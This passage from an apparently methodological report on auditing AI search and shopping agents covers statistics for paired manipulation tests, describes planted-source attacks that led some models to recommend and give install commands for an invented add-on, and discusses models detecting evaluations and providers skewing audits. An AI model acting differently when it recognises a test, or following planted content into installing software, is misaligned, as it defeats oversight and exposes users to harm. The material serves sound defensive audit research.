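| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |

Guo and colleagues examined the recordings to see why the two kinds of agent differed. Faint close buttons on pop-ups were hard to see in a screenshot but appeared in the page code. With disguised advertisements, the software that labelled the buttons sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above them. These explanations are tentative, because no difference between two agents on a single type of design was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

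The results depend on debatable scoring rules. In the hidden-information tests, an agent failed if it never clicked the text that concealed an extra fee. An agent that has found the right product may have little reason to click, so the low scores could reflect a tendency to skip unneeded clicks as much as manipulation. The researchers also excluded the 6% to 13% of runs in which the agent did not respond to the design. In one such run, an agent kept reloading a page with a pop-up until it ran out of tries. The pop-up may have caused that failure, so an audit should count it as a separate outcome.

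SusBench compared agents with people but had no control arm of plain pages. An auditor could easily add one by using the extension to randomly insert either the manipulative design or a plain version of the same choice. The method only works when the agent runs in a browser the auditor controls. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent through the company's sample code and warn that the commercial product might behave differently.

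### Serving random versions to visiting agents

An auditor who owns a website can test agents that run elsewhere by randomly assigning each one a page version, as described earlier, and recording whether it adds a warranty, submits a form or leaves. An auditor who also sends the agents, by giving commercial products a fixed set of tasks, knows what each agent was trying to do.

The auditor could instead wait for agents that strangers send. This would test the products, settings and tasks that people use in practice, but those people would not have consented to take part. The auditor also would not know the agents' instructions, so some users might have wanted the warranty their agent bought. Random assignment would still make the two groups of visitors comparable on average.

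Identifying the agents is harder. Suppose the manipulative version raises the share of shopping agents that accept a warranty from 10% to 25%, but 40% of the visitors that the server classifies as agents are crawlers, programs that index pages and never buy anything. The measured rates will be 6% and 15%, a difference of 9 points instead of 15. The server has to classify visitors by what they did before they saw either version. For example, if it used the length of the visit, a version that made agents leave early would also change which visitors it counted as agents.

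ABxLab comes close to this design because it gives agents different versions of the same page. But in ABxLab, SusBench, and the tests by Ersoy and colleagues and by Allouah and colleagues, the researchers launched the agents themselves, so none of the four experiments measured how agents sent by the public behave on a site they happen to visit.

### From recommendation to install command

An agent that can run software may be one step away from acting on what it recommends. In their ten manipulated scenarios about OpenClaw add-ons, Chen and colleagues planted three sources that appeared independent. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on every time and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios without manipulation.

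They then used the same kind of manipulation on six tasks, including payroll and financial trading, in each of three agent programs. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases, the newer GPT-5.5 in 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

GPT-5.4-mini had recommended the target in only 2.3% of runs when it faced three such sources on health, finance, law and consumer technology, but that resistance did not carry over to software add-ons. If the researchers are right that the model relied mostly on its training, it may have had too little information about these new programs to reject an unfamiliar add-on. An audit of a coding agent should therefore test installation directly.

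This experiment measured whether an answer contained a command, and nobody ran the command. A user might check the add-on before installing it, while an agent with permission to run commands might install it immediately. To measure installation, the auditor could run the agent on an isolated computer with no real data and offer it a harmless package that only records its own installation. The control arm would offer the same package without the false sources, since some agents may install whatever is available.

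### Payment, permission and user settings

On a real shopping site, the auditor has to stop the agent before it spends money. Software that blocks the final click is better than an instruction not to pay, because the instruction might make the agent more careful in both arms and hide the manipulation's effect. The block should come late enough for the agent to meet the whole manipulation and respond to it. An agent that puts an overpriced ticket in the cart might remove it when the full price appears, so an audit that stopped at the cart would overstate the harm. It would also miss a warranty that the shop adds on the payment page. On a purpose-built site, the agent can complete the purchase with a fictitious card.

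Both halves of a pair need a fresh session, which SusBench provided for each task, and equivalent test accounts with the same delivery area, the same purchase history and an empty cart. Using test accounts doesn't settle whether a shop permits agents, which is at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

Many agents ask the user for permission before an important step, so the auditor also has to decide how the simulated user replies. OpenAI's agent did this often in SusBench, where Guo and colleagues had a language model answer "yes" to every request, so the agent's score describes a user who approves everything. Suppose an agent tries to buy an unwanted warranty in 40 of 100 runs and asks permission in 30 of those 40. Running the audit with a user who always refuses and again with one who always agrees would give a range of 10 to 40 warranties. The auditor should also record whether the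 request mentioned the warranty, because a user who sees only "Complete the purchase?" has little chance of catching it.

The user's instructions can also change the result. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Adding an instruction to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some effect of position remained. In ABxLab, agents treated preferences such as a tight budget almost as fixed rules. Warnings about dark patterns had a limited effect in the tests by Ersoy and colleagues. Even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular design reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

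An auditor should test the default settings first, since many users never change them, and then vary the budget, the reasoning level and the permission policy one at a time. Each setting needs its own control arm. For example, an agent with a tight budget will buy fewer warranties with or without manipulation, so comparing its treated runs with control runs that had no budget limit would make it look more resistant to manipulation than it is.

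## How many pairs are needed and how to analyse them

When a pair has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the system recommended a brand, it falls into one of four groups. This table shows a hypothetical audit of 100 pairs, each on a different question:

| | Control: recommended | Control: not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated: recommended | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Treated: not recommended | 3 | 77 | 80 |
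| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The treated rate is 20% and the control rate is 8%, so the effect is 12 percentage points. The 82 pairs whose halves agree add equally to both rates and cancel out, so the effect comes entirely from the 18 discordant pairs: (15 − 3) / 100 = 12 points.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only these discordant pairs. If the planted content had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour the control arm or the treated arm. The p-value is 0.0075, the chance that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 3 in either direction.

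With few discordant pairs, even a one-sided result can be due to chance. The probability that n fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five tosses and 0.031 for six. The exact two-sided test therefore needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. If one pair goes against the others, there must be at least eight others. An audit of 1,000 pairs with only five discordant ones cannot reach significance, even if all five go the same way.

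### Working out the sample size

Power is the chance that an audit will find a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, the approximate number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Here d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the effect, both as proportions. In the example, d is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 and δ is 0.12. The numerator is (0.832 + 0.342)² = 1.378, and dividing it by 0.0144 gives 96 pairs.

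The treated and control rates alone do not determine this number, because the same two rates are compatible with different amounts of disagreement:

| Recommended in both arms | Treated arm only | Control arm only | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 0% | 63 |
| 5% | 15% | 3% | 96 |
| 1.6% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 133 |
| 0% | 20% | 8% | 151 |

In the third row, answers within a pair are uncorrelated, meaning that two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to two different questions. Matching therefore gains nothing, and an unmatched audit would need about 131 questions in each arm, nearly the same number of runs as 133 pairs.

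The formula also slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed for the exact test, which has about 77% power with 96 pairs, so an auditor should add a few more.

Vuolo and colleagues warn that the discordant shares are hard to know before a study begins, and that power falls as they grow. Their calculations use data from their own audit, *The Edge of Stigma*, in which pairs of young men applied for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Employers called back the applicants with an arrest about 4 percentage points less often. With a true difference of 4 points, 300 pairs would have given 80% power only if no more than about 6% of employers responded differently to the two applicants.

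In a later chapter of the book edited by Gaddis, they compare matched and unmatched designs. They had earlier said that matching needs a smaller sample when more than half of the pairs agree. They now add that an unmatched design can still need fewer observations even then, depending on how common the outcome is. In the example above, with rates of 20% and 8%, about 75% of pairs would agree even without any correlation, mostly because neither run recommended the brand. Matching helps only to the extent that pairs agree more often than this.

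An audit with too little power can also exaggerate the effects it finds. If 10 of 100 pairs are discordant, the result is significant under the exact test only if they split at least 9 to 1, a measured effect of at least 8 points. A manipulation with a true effect of 4 points could reach significance only in an audit that overestimated it by at least a factor of two.

### A worked analysis of 143 pairs

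*TourMart* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led the Fudan study) applied McNemar's test to a simulated travel agency whose assistant had an incentive to promote holidays that paid a higher commission. This is steering by a seller rather than manipulation by a third party, but the statistics are the same.

In each pair, a language model playing a traveller considered the same hotel and flight package twice. In the treated version, the package came with a message from another language model told to maximise commission. In the control version, it came with only a statement of the price, commission rate and extras. The traveller model rated how the message made the package seem, and a fixed formula turned its ratings into a decision to accept or reject.

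The published rates and discordant counts give the full table for the main traveller model:

| | Factual message: accepted | Factual message: rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sales message: accepted | 69 | 12 |
| Sales message: rejected | 1 | 61 |

The effect is (12 − 1) / 143, or 7.69 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 12 points and an exact p-value of 0.003. If Liu had collected the same acceptance rates, 57% and 49%, from two separate groups of 143 travellers instead of in pairs, the p-value would have been about 0.19.

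The effect applies only to close decisions, because Liu selected cases in which the message could tip the traveller either way. Including travellers who were certain to accept or refuse would have lowered the effect. Similarly, an audit of AI search would overstate a manipulator's usual gain if it used only questions on which a brand was already close to being recommended.

The result also depends on what counts as a pair. The raw data contained several versions of some combinations of scenario, traveller and package, and the main analysis kept only the last version of each. Counting every version as its own pair gives 409 pairs and changes the size of the effect. Liu disclosed this and released the data for both analyses. Even so, an audit plan should define a pair before anyone sees the results.

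A second traveller model produced five discordant pairs, all in the expected direction. This gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five discordant pairs. Liu then widened the selection rule to reach 270 pairs. All eight discordant pairs now favoured the sales message, an effect of 2.96 percentage points with a p-value of 0.008. Extending a study after a near miss raises the risk of a false positive. If an auditor tests once and then again after doubling the sample, the risk rises from 5% to about 8%. The second p-value is still significant after correcting for this, but the new pairs used messages from the same source, so they are not an independent replication.

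### Differences between identical runs

Two identical runs can return different results, and the auditor needs to know how often this happens. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak et al., 2013) examined how much Google tailored its results to each user. Because results also varied for other reasons, such as updates to the index, the study sent duplicate queries at the same time from matching control accounts. It used the differences between the duplicates to measure noise, and counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of results.

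AI search is probably noisier, since more than 40% of ChatGPT's candidate pages in the 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues turned up in only one of 20 runs. How much this affects an audit depends on the outcome it measures, because a system could retrieve different pages every time and still recommend the same mattress.

Duplicate control runs also help with the problem that Vuolo and colleagues raised, because an auditor can use them to estimate the discordant share before the main audit. In a hypothetical pilot, an auditor runs 100 questions twice without any planted content. The system recommends the brand in 8% of runs, and the two runs disagree on six questions, about three in each direction. If the planted content adds 12 points and leaves the control-only share at 3%, the auditor can expect a planted-only share of 15% in the main audit, as in the first example.

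Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate. Six disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 12%, so the main audit would need between 79 and 132 pairs. Planning for 132 is safer.

Some auditors, including Chen and colleagues in SearchGEO, reduce noise by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. Setting it to zero makes runs easier to reproduce but departs from the consumer product, where the provider chooses how random the output is.

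Repeating each arm also lets an auditor estimate how much the results vary by chance. The economist Guido Imbens, cited in a World Bank article on matched pairs, points out that researchers cannot estimate this within a pair that has only one treated and one control unit. They can use the variation between pairs instead, but this may overstate the uncertainty if the effect differs from pair to pair. An auditor of software can run each question at least twice in each arm to see whether a planted page had different effects on different questions or the results varied by chance.

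### Ten runs are not ten questions

Repeating a question makes the estimate for that question more precise but provides much less information about other questions. If a system recommends a fake supplement in nine of ten runs on one question, the tenth run adds little to the first nine.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the results within a group are. It is zero if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and one if all runs on a task give the same result. With m runs on each task, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

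effective runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

For ten runs on each of 44 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 440 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 80. More repetition soon stops helping:

| Runs per task | Total runs on 44 tasks | Effective runs if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 88 | 59 |
| 5 | 220 | 73 |
| 10 | 440 | 80 |
| 50 | 2,200 | 86 |

The effective number here cannot exceed 88, however many times the auditor repeats the tasks. If the auditor could write 440 good tasks, running each one once would give far more information from the same 440 runs.

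In a paired audit, the relevant correlation is between the effects (the treated result minus the control result), not the raw answers. If a brand is more popular on some questions than others, but the planted page adds 12 points on every question, pairing removes the difference in popularity and the correlation between effects is close to zero. The correlation is high when the page works well on some questions and not at all on others.

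McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, so applying it to all 440 pairs would usually give a p-value that is too small. A simple solution is to calculate the average effect for each task and analyse the 44 averages. Another is a permutation test, which treats the labels "treated" and "control" as if they meant nothing. The auditor repeatedly swaps the labels at random, swapping them together for all runs on the same task, and counts how often the resulting effect is at least as large as the real one. Liu swapped labels by scenario in TourMart because its 143 pairs came from 88 scenarios.

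### What zero successes can rule out

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not recommend the manipulator's product in any of SearchGEO's 264 treated cases, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate were r and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − r)²⁶⁴. That chance falls to 5% when r is 1.1%, so 1.1% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit.

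But the 264 cases came from only 44 questions, each tested with six kinds of manipulation. If a model that resists one kind on a given question always resists the others too, the six cases give no more information than one. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/44), or 6.6%. The actual limit lies somewhere between this and the limit for 264 independent cases. It can't be pinned down from these results because the model never failed, so there are no failures from which to estimate clustering by question.

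The higher figure also applies to each kind of manipulation on its own. Only 44 cases used three sources linked by citations, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of 6% for that attack. An auditor would need about 300 different questions without a success to bring the upper limit for a single attack down to 1%.

Other models' results did cluster by subject, with three linked sources succeeding far more often on consumer technology than on finance. The 66% rate for consumer technology rests on 143 cases but only 11 questions. Its margin of error would be about 8 points if all the cases were independent, but about 28 if only the questions were.

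### The Fudan intervals

The same problem is larger in the Fudan study, because it asked the same products about the same topics every day for a week. Liu and colleagues report that 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a planted article, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3% to 20.0%. They calculated that interval as if every response were independent. But Grok, for example, cited an article about the invented protocol in 30 of the 32 responses it gave after first finding one, and never cited the articles on the other two topics.

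The published counts cover 30 combinations of product and topic, with about 33 responses each, and 16 of the combinations never produced a citation. A rough correction that treats the combinations as the independent units gives a margin of error of about 9 points instead of 2, so the interval runs from roughly 8% to 27%. The study's interval for markers, 6.0% to 9.3%, is also too narrow.

Even the wider interval describes only how products might vary on these three topics. Citation rates differed so much between topics that three are too few to predict the result for a fourth.

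The replication with ten topics provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues report a citation rate of 32.4% across 2,100 responses, with an interval from 30.4% to 34.4%. The rates for individual topics ranged from zero to 58%, which implies a margin of error of at least 10 points when topics, rather than responses, are the units of analysis.

Their interval for the share of topics with any success runs from 59.6% to 98.2%. It uses topics as the units and reflects much more realistically how little ten topics can establish.

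### Finding no effect

If an audit is small, a statistically non-significant result is only weak evidence that the system resists manipulation. An influential 2005 study by Pager and Quillian compared what employers said about hiring with what they did and found no clear association. *Do Employers Walk the Talk After All* re-examined that study and suggests that it had too little statistical power to detect even a strong association.

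An auditor who wants to show that a product resists manipulation should first decide what effect would be too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points. The audit supports resistance only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect is below that figure. If the true effect is zero and 10% of pairs are discordant, the auditor needs about 250 independent pairs for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit falls below 5 points.

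For the same reason, a provider should not be able to pass an audit by allowing only a few queries. Reporting the interval beside every estimate shows when the data are too limited to support a conclusion. An estimated effect of 2 points tells readers almost nothing about the product if the interval runs from −8 to 12, but an interval from 0 to 4 would suggest that the tested manipulation has little effect.

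### Testing many products and attacks

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. Comparing each of 13 models with every other model takes 78 tests. If the models were all equally easy to manipulate and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about four of the 78 would appear significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00064. Even if all the discordant cases go in the same direction, a comparison then needs at least 12 of them to be significant, instead of six. The correction protects well against false positives but misses many real differences, so auditors should limit the number of main comparisons in advance. They can label the others as exploratory and test any interesting result again on new questions.

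McNemar's test also works for comparing two models that faced the same cases. For each case, the auditor records whether only the first model recommended the manipulator's product, only the second, both or neither. Chen and colleagues publish these counts for models from the same company. The p-values below follow from their counts for three Gemini models, treating the 264 cases as independent:

| Models compared | Only the first misled | Only the second misled | p-value |
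|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2%) and 3.5 Flash (25.8%) | 23 | 35 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (25.8%) and 3 Flash (31.4%) | 19 | 34 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2%) and 3 Flash (31.4%) | 18 | 45 | 0.001 |

With three comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, and only the difference between the highest and lowest rates meets it. Accounting for the 44 shared questions would probably weaken the evidence further. The results therefore do not establish where Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs in the order. They also do not establish the order at the top of the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed a target twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but two discordant cases in the same direction give a p-value of 0.5.

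The Bonferroni correction is unnecessarily strict when tests overlap heavily, as they did in TourMart. Liu calculated the effect under 36 settings of the formula that decided whether the traveller accepted. Neighbouring settings gave similar results, so the 36 tests were far from independent. Liu randomly shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time recalculating all 36 effects and keeping only the largest. The largest real effect was 10.49 points for the main traveller model, and fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles matched it. For the second model, the largest effect was 7.69 points, with a p-value of 0.008.

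Subgroups need similar care. TourMart's main result combined three levels of how much the assistant knew about the traveller's preferences:

| Strength of the information about preferences | Pairs | Discordant pairs (for and against the sales message) | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 3 and 0 | 6.5 points | 0.25 |
| Medium | 42 | 1 and 1 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| High | 55 | 8 and 0 | 14.5 points | 0.008 |

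Liu suggests that more closely targeted messages steer travellers more. The effect is largest at the highest level of targeting but does not rise steadily from level to level, and the medium level has only two discordant pairs. Liu treats the subgroup results as exploratory.

### Ranking products without ranking luck

Readers of an audit usually want to know which product is easiest to manipulate. The product with the highest measured effect often ranks first through a mix of real vulnerability and chance, so its measured effect tends to exceed its true one. For the product that ranks safest, the measured effect tends to be too low.

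The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters faced this problem when they compared employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, about 770 each on average. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. After allowing for chance, they estimated that this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies.

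They then identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, while holding the false discovery rate to 5%. That rate is the expected share of false accusations among the companies named, so on average about one of the 23 could be wrong. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false accusation. A public authority might reasonably accept the looser standard when deciding which companies to investigate, but perhaps not when imposing fines.

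To estimate each company's gap, they used empirical Bayes methods, which combine its own result with what the other companies show about the usual range. In the simplest version, the adjusted effect is

adjusted effect = average + w × (measured effect − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true effects between products and s is the standard error of the measurement. The noisier the measurement, the closer the adjusted effect moves to the average. If search products have an average effect of 12 points, and τ and s are both 5 points, then w is 0.5. A product measured at 22 points gets an adjusted effect of 17, and one measured at 2 points gets 7.

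The ranking can still be uncertain after this adjustment. With the same figures and normally distributed errors, two products measured at 14 and 10 points would have adjusted effects of 13 and 11, and there would be about a 34% chance that the second was actually easier to manipulate. A league table that ranked one above the other would not show this uncertainty.

In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), Kline, Rose and Walters therefore sorted 97 employers into a few grades. Their method puts companies in different grades only when the data support the ordering well enough, and lets the user choose how to balance avoiding wrong orderings against producing a more detailed ranking. They publish each company's estimated gap and its uncertainty beside the grade.

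An auditor of AI search could grade products in the same way, but usually has ten or so to compare instead of about 100. With so few products, the spread of true effects, τ, is hard to estimate, and the adjusted effects depend heavily on it. If τ in the example were 2 points instead of 5, w would fall to 0.14 and the product measured at 22 points would have an adjusted effect of 13.4 instead of 17. Auditors would then do better to publish each product's effect with its interval and the results of the paired comparisons, and to group products whose effects are too close to tell apart with the data.

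## Keeping the audit from being recognised

An audit measures ordinary behaviour only if the audited party believes it is dealing with an ordinary customer. In email audits, recipients can stop believing this partway through, as happened in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021). The researchers emailed 118 US mortgage loan officers four times each, a week apart, asking for help with a loan. Two of the emails came from fictitious same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples, in random order.

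| Email | Replies to different-gender couples | Replies to same-gender couples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 points |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 points |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 points |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 points |

A loan officer may occasionally hear from a same-gender couple, but getting similar emails from two such couples within a month is unusual. The researchers could not confirm that any officer had noticed, but inferred it from the change in replies. They suggest that some officers took more care to answer same-gender couples, and that by the fourth email many had stopped answering anyone. Both reactions shrink the measured gap in reply rates. The gap was 11.4 percentage points across all four emails, but 27.2 points when the researchers kept only the first two emails and dropped any second email from a same-gender couple. An unrelated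 event in the fourth week could have reduced replies overall, but that would not easily explain why replies to different-gender couples fell more. The study was a small pilot, so the true size of the bias is uncertain.

The same reasoning applies to an AI audit. If the audited party recognises a share r of the pairs, then

measured effect = (1 − r) × ordinary effect + r × effect when recognised

Suppose planted pages raise a recommendation rate by 20 percentage points in ordinary use but have no effect when the system recognises a test. If the system recognises 30% of pairs as tests, the audit will measure an average effect of 14 points. Recognition biases the result towards zero here, but if the system were easier to manipulate when it recognised a test, the audit would overstate the effect.

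Four parties can notice an AI audit:

| Observer | Likely bias in the effect | Main check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually too small; too large if it treats the task as a harmless simulation | Blind ratings of realism | Real conversations for comparison |
| The provider | Too small if it blocks test pages; unclear if it limits automated accounts | The same questions from ordinary people's accounts | Hundreds of extra answers |
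| The publishing site | Too small if it removes test pages faster than a manipulator's | Daily visits from a logged-out browser | Some labour |
| The public | Either direction | Early and late pairs, plus unannounced topics | Fewer topics in the first report |

### What the model can infer

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models. The newest model from each of three major developers had the highest AUROC in its family.

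These scores do not measure how well a model would spot a test among shopping questions, because Li and colleagues used mainly chats, benchmark questions and coding sessions, and asked the models directly whether each one was a test. They treat the result as an upper bound, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to work it out unprompted.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 5.38% of them as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When the researchers had the model write a new final answer to real conversations, the rate was 5.12%.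 A plain question about mattresses should therefore attract little suspicion, although the study did not test planted web pages.

Auditors outside the companies can also start from questions that real users have asked. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that hand-written test prompts may be recognisable and propose using public collections of real chats instead. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* took its 117 product questions from two such collections and kept the users' original spelling. The questions had a median length of eight words.

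Realistic questions do not help if the rest of the setting looks artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, by taking real coding tasks and running them inside the test software. An auditor of AI search could compare three sets of transcripts in the same way:

1. Real users' conversations.
2. The same users' questions, asked again through the auditor's set-up with no planted page.
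3. The audit's own control and treated runs.

If raters find the second set less realistic than the first, the set-up is making the audit recognisable. If only the third set looks artificial, the audit's questions or pages are the cause.

The raters can be people or models, but they should not know which set a transcript came from. Li and colleagues found two sources of error when models do the rating. First, using a fixed set of rating questions understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC, so the auditor should try several questions on a small sample for each model. The questions they list include whether an interaction arose from "a genuine real-world need" and whether anyone would suffer from a subtly wrong answer. Second, which model wrote the answers in the real conversations explained 11% of the variation in scores. Comparing ChatGPT's audit answers with Claude's everyday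 answers could therefore make the audit look artificial, or realistic, just because the two models write differently.

Audits of agents also need convincing replies from websites and tools. Williams and colleagues simulated tool replies in coding sessions and asked another model to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one. With a basic simulator, the model picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of comparisons. Giving the simulator the original session, the matching code, past tool replies and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Building such an environment takes much more work than writing natural questions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that takes less work, a filter that scores each simulated message for realism and sends low-scoring ones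 back for revision.

Reading a model's answers for signs of suspicion is a poor substitute for these ratings. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

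Deleting runs in which the system says it may be part of a test could bias the results, because the planted page may have prompted the remark. The deletions would then remove a particular kind of treated run and leave its control partner. It is safer to rate the questions for realism before assigning them to arms, then check whether the effect differs between the more and less realistic ones.

A model can flag a page as suspicious without detecting that the page is part of a test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged Chen and colleagues' planted sources as possibly coordinated, it was doing what a search product should do with fake reviews. The result would be misleading only if the model was responding to something that a real manipulator's pages would lack, such as 44 invented brands with the same style of name.

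The direction of the bias is less certain for agents. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether models behave as intended. A model may behave more carefully during a test, but Li and colleagues note that it may also behave badly because it believes a simulation has no consequences. An agent that recognises a mock shop might buy an overpriced warranty that it would refuse in a real shop.

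The auditor can test whether a suspicious detail matters by removing it and seeing whether the result changes. But any rewording may change the result, so a third version should replace the detail with neutral text of the same length. Thomson used this kind of placebo in Prism, a tool for studying how details of a test affect its outcome.

### When the provider knows who is asking

A provider can skew an audit without identifying the auditor if it can predict the questions. Meta publishes a searchable library of the ads on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it to check how well the company was removing scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent.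 This removed some real scams, but also made the results Meta believed regulators were seeing look cleaner.

In AI search, the equivalent would be for a provider to block an auditor's test pages without making the product any better at judging other pages. The provider may need to change very few answers to pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 400 decisions, split equally between two groups, in which the gap between the groups exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. The provider can pass by changing two answers. In an audit of 200 pairs, each changed answer moves the measured effect by half a percentage point, so a provider could reduce an effect of 12 points to 5 by changing 14 of the 400 answers.

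Godinot and colleagues calculate how likely an auditor is to catch this by including check questions with known answers:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

The auditor's chance of catching a provider that changes answers depends on the share of answers changed, the number of check questions, and how likely a check question is to look like any other. With 20 check questions that the provider cannot tell from the rest, the auditor has a 51% chance of catching a provider that changes 14 of 400 answers, but only a 10% chance if it changes two.

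Their stronger remedy hides the audit inside a much larger set of questions. The provider must answer all of them, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor read only some of the answers without revealing which. A provider that wants to hide a problem must then falsify many more answers. The remedy requires the provider's cooperation, so it suits a regulator better than an outside researcher.

Outside researchers can make an audit harder to recognise by mixing test questions with ordinary ones and spreading them over time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) models a platform that shows one system to its users and another to the auditor, and notes that this deception is easier when the platform sees every audit question before answering any. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual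 questions and send them to a different model. Both papers examine what a dishonest provider could do, and neither is evidence that any AI search company does it.

Known answers work less well as a check on AI search, because honest answers vary from run to run. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists another defence, comparing the answers with an independent trusted source. That source could be ordinary people who volunteer to ask the same questions at the same time from their own accounts. If the brand was recommended in 13% of the auditor's treated runs and 20% of the volunteers' runs, about 440 independent answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. History and memory in the volunteers' accounts could also cause a gap, so some volunteers should use new accounts.

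Providers may also treat automated accounts differently without meaning to mislead an auditor, for example by limiting their traffic. To reduce the load and avoid triggering bot detection, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* capped its queries at 150 every three hours, waited two hours after reaching any limit, and rotated repeated runs among several accounts. At that pace, asking 200 questions ten times in each arm would take more than three days of continuous querying. The researchers kept the network and subscription level the same, but could not rule out that a provider was secretly testing different versions of its product on different accounts.

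### The programming interface is a different product

Querying a model through its API avoids most of these limits but changes what the auditor measures. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* sent each product question to the consumer product and then, typically 0.17 seconds after capturing the answer, to the API. It measured overlap as the number of website domains shown in both answers divided by the number shown in either.

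| Average overlap in domains | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Consumer product and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The first two rows show how much the sources vary when the access method stays the same. Sources from the product and the API overlap much less than the sources in those rows, even though the repeated questions were usually hours apart. The researchers matched the API models to the consumer products as closely as they could but could not confirm that the models were identical, so some of the difference may come from the models.

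*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found even less agreement between the chat product and the API on two sets of benchmark questions. The two shared only 4% of their cited pages and 7% of domains.

Differences between a system's API and its consumer product can bias a manipulation audit in a predictable direction. Gemini's API was 29 percentage points more likely than its consumer product to display Reddit, and 44 points more likely to display YouTube. An API audit of planted Reddit posts could therefore overstate how often such posts reach users of the consumer product.

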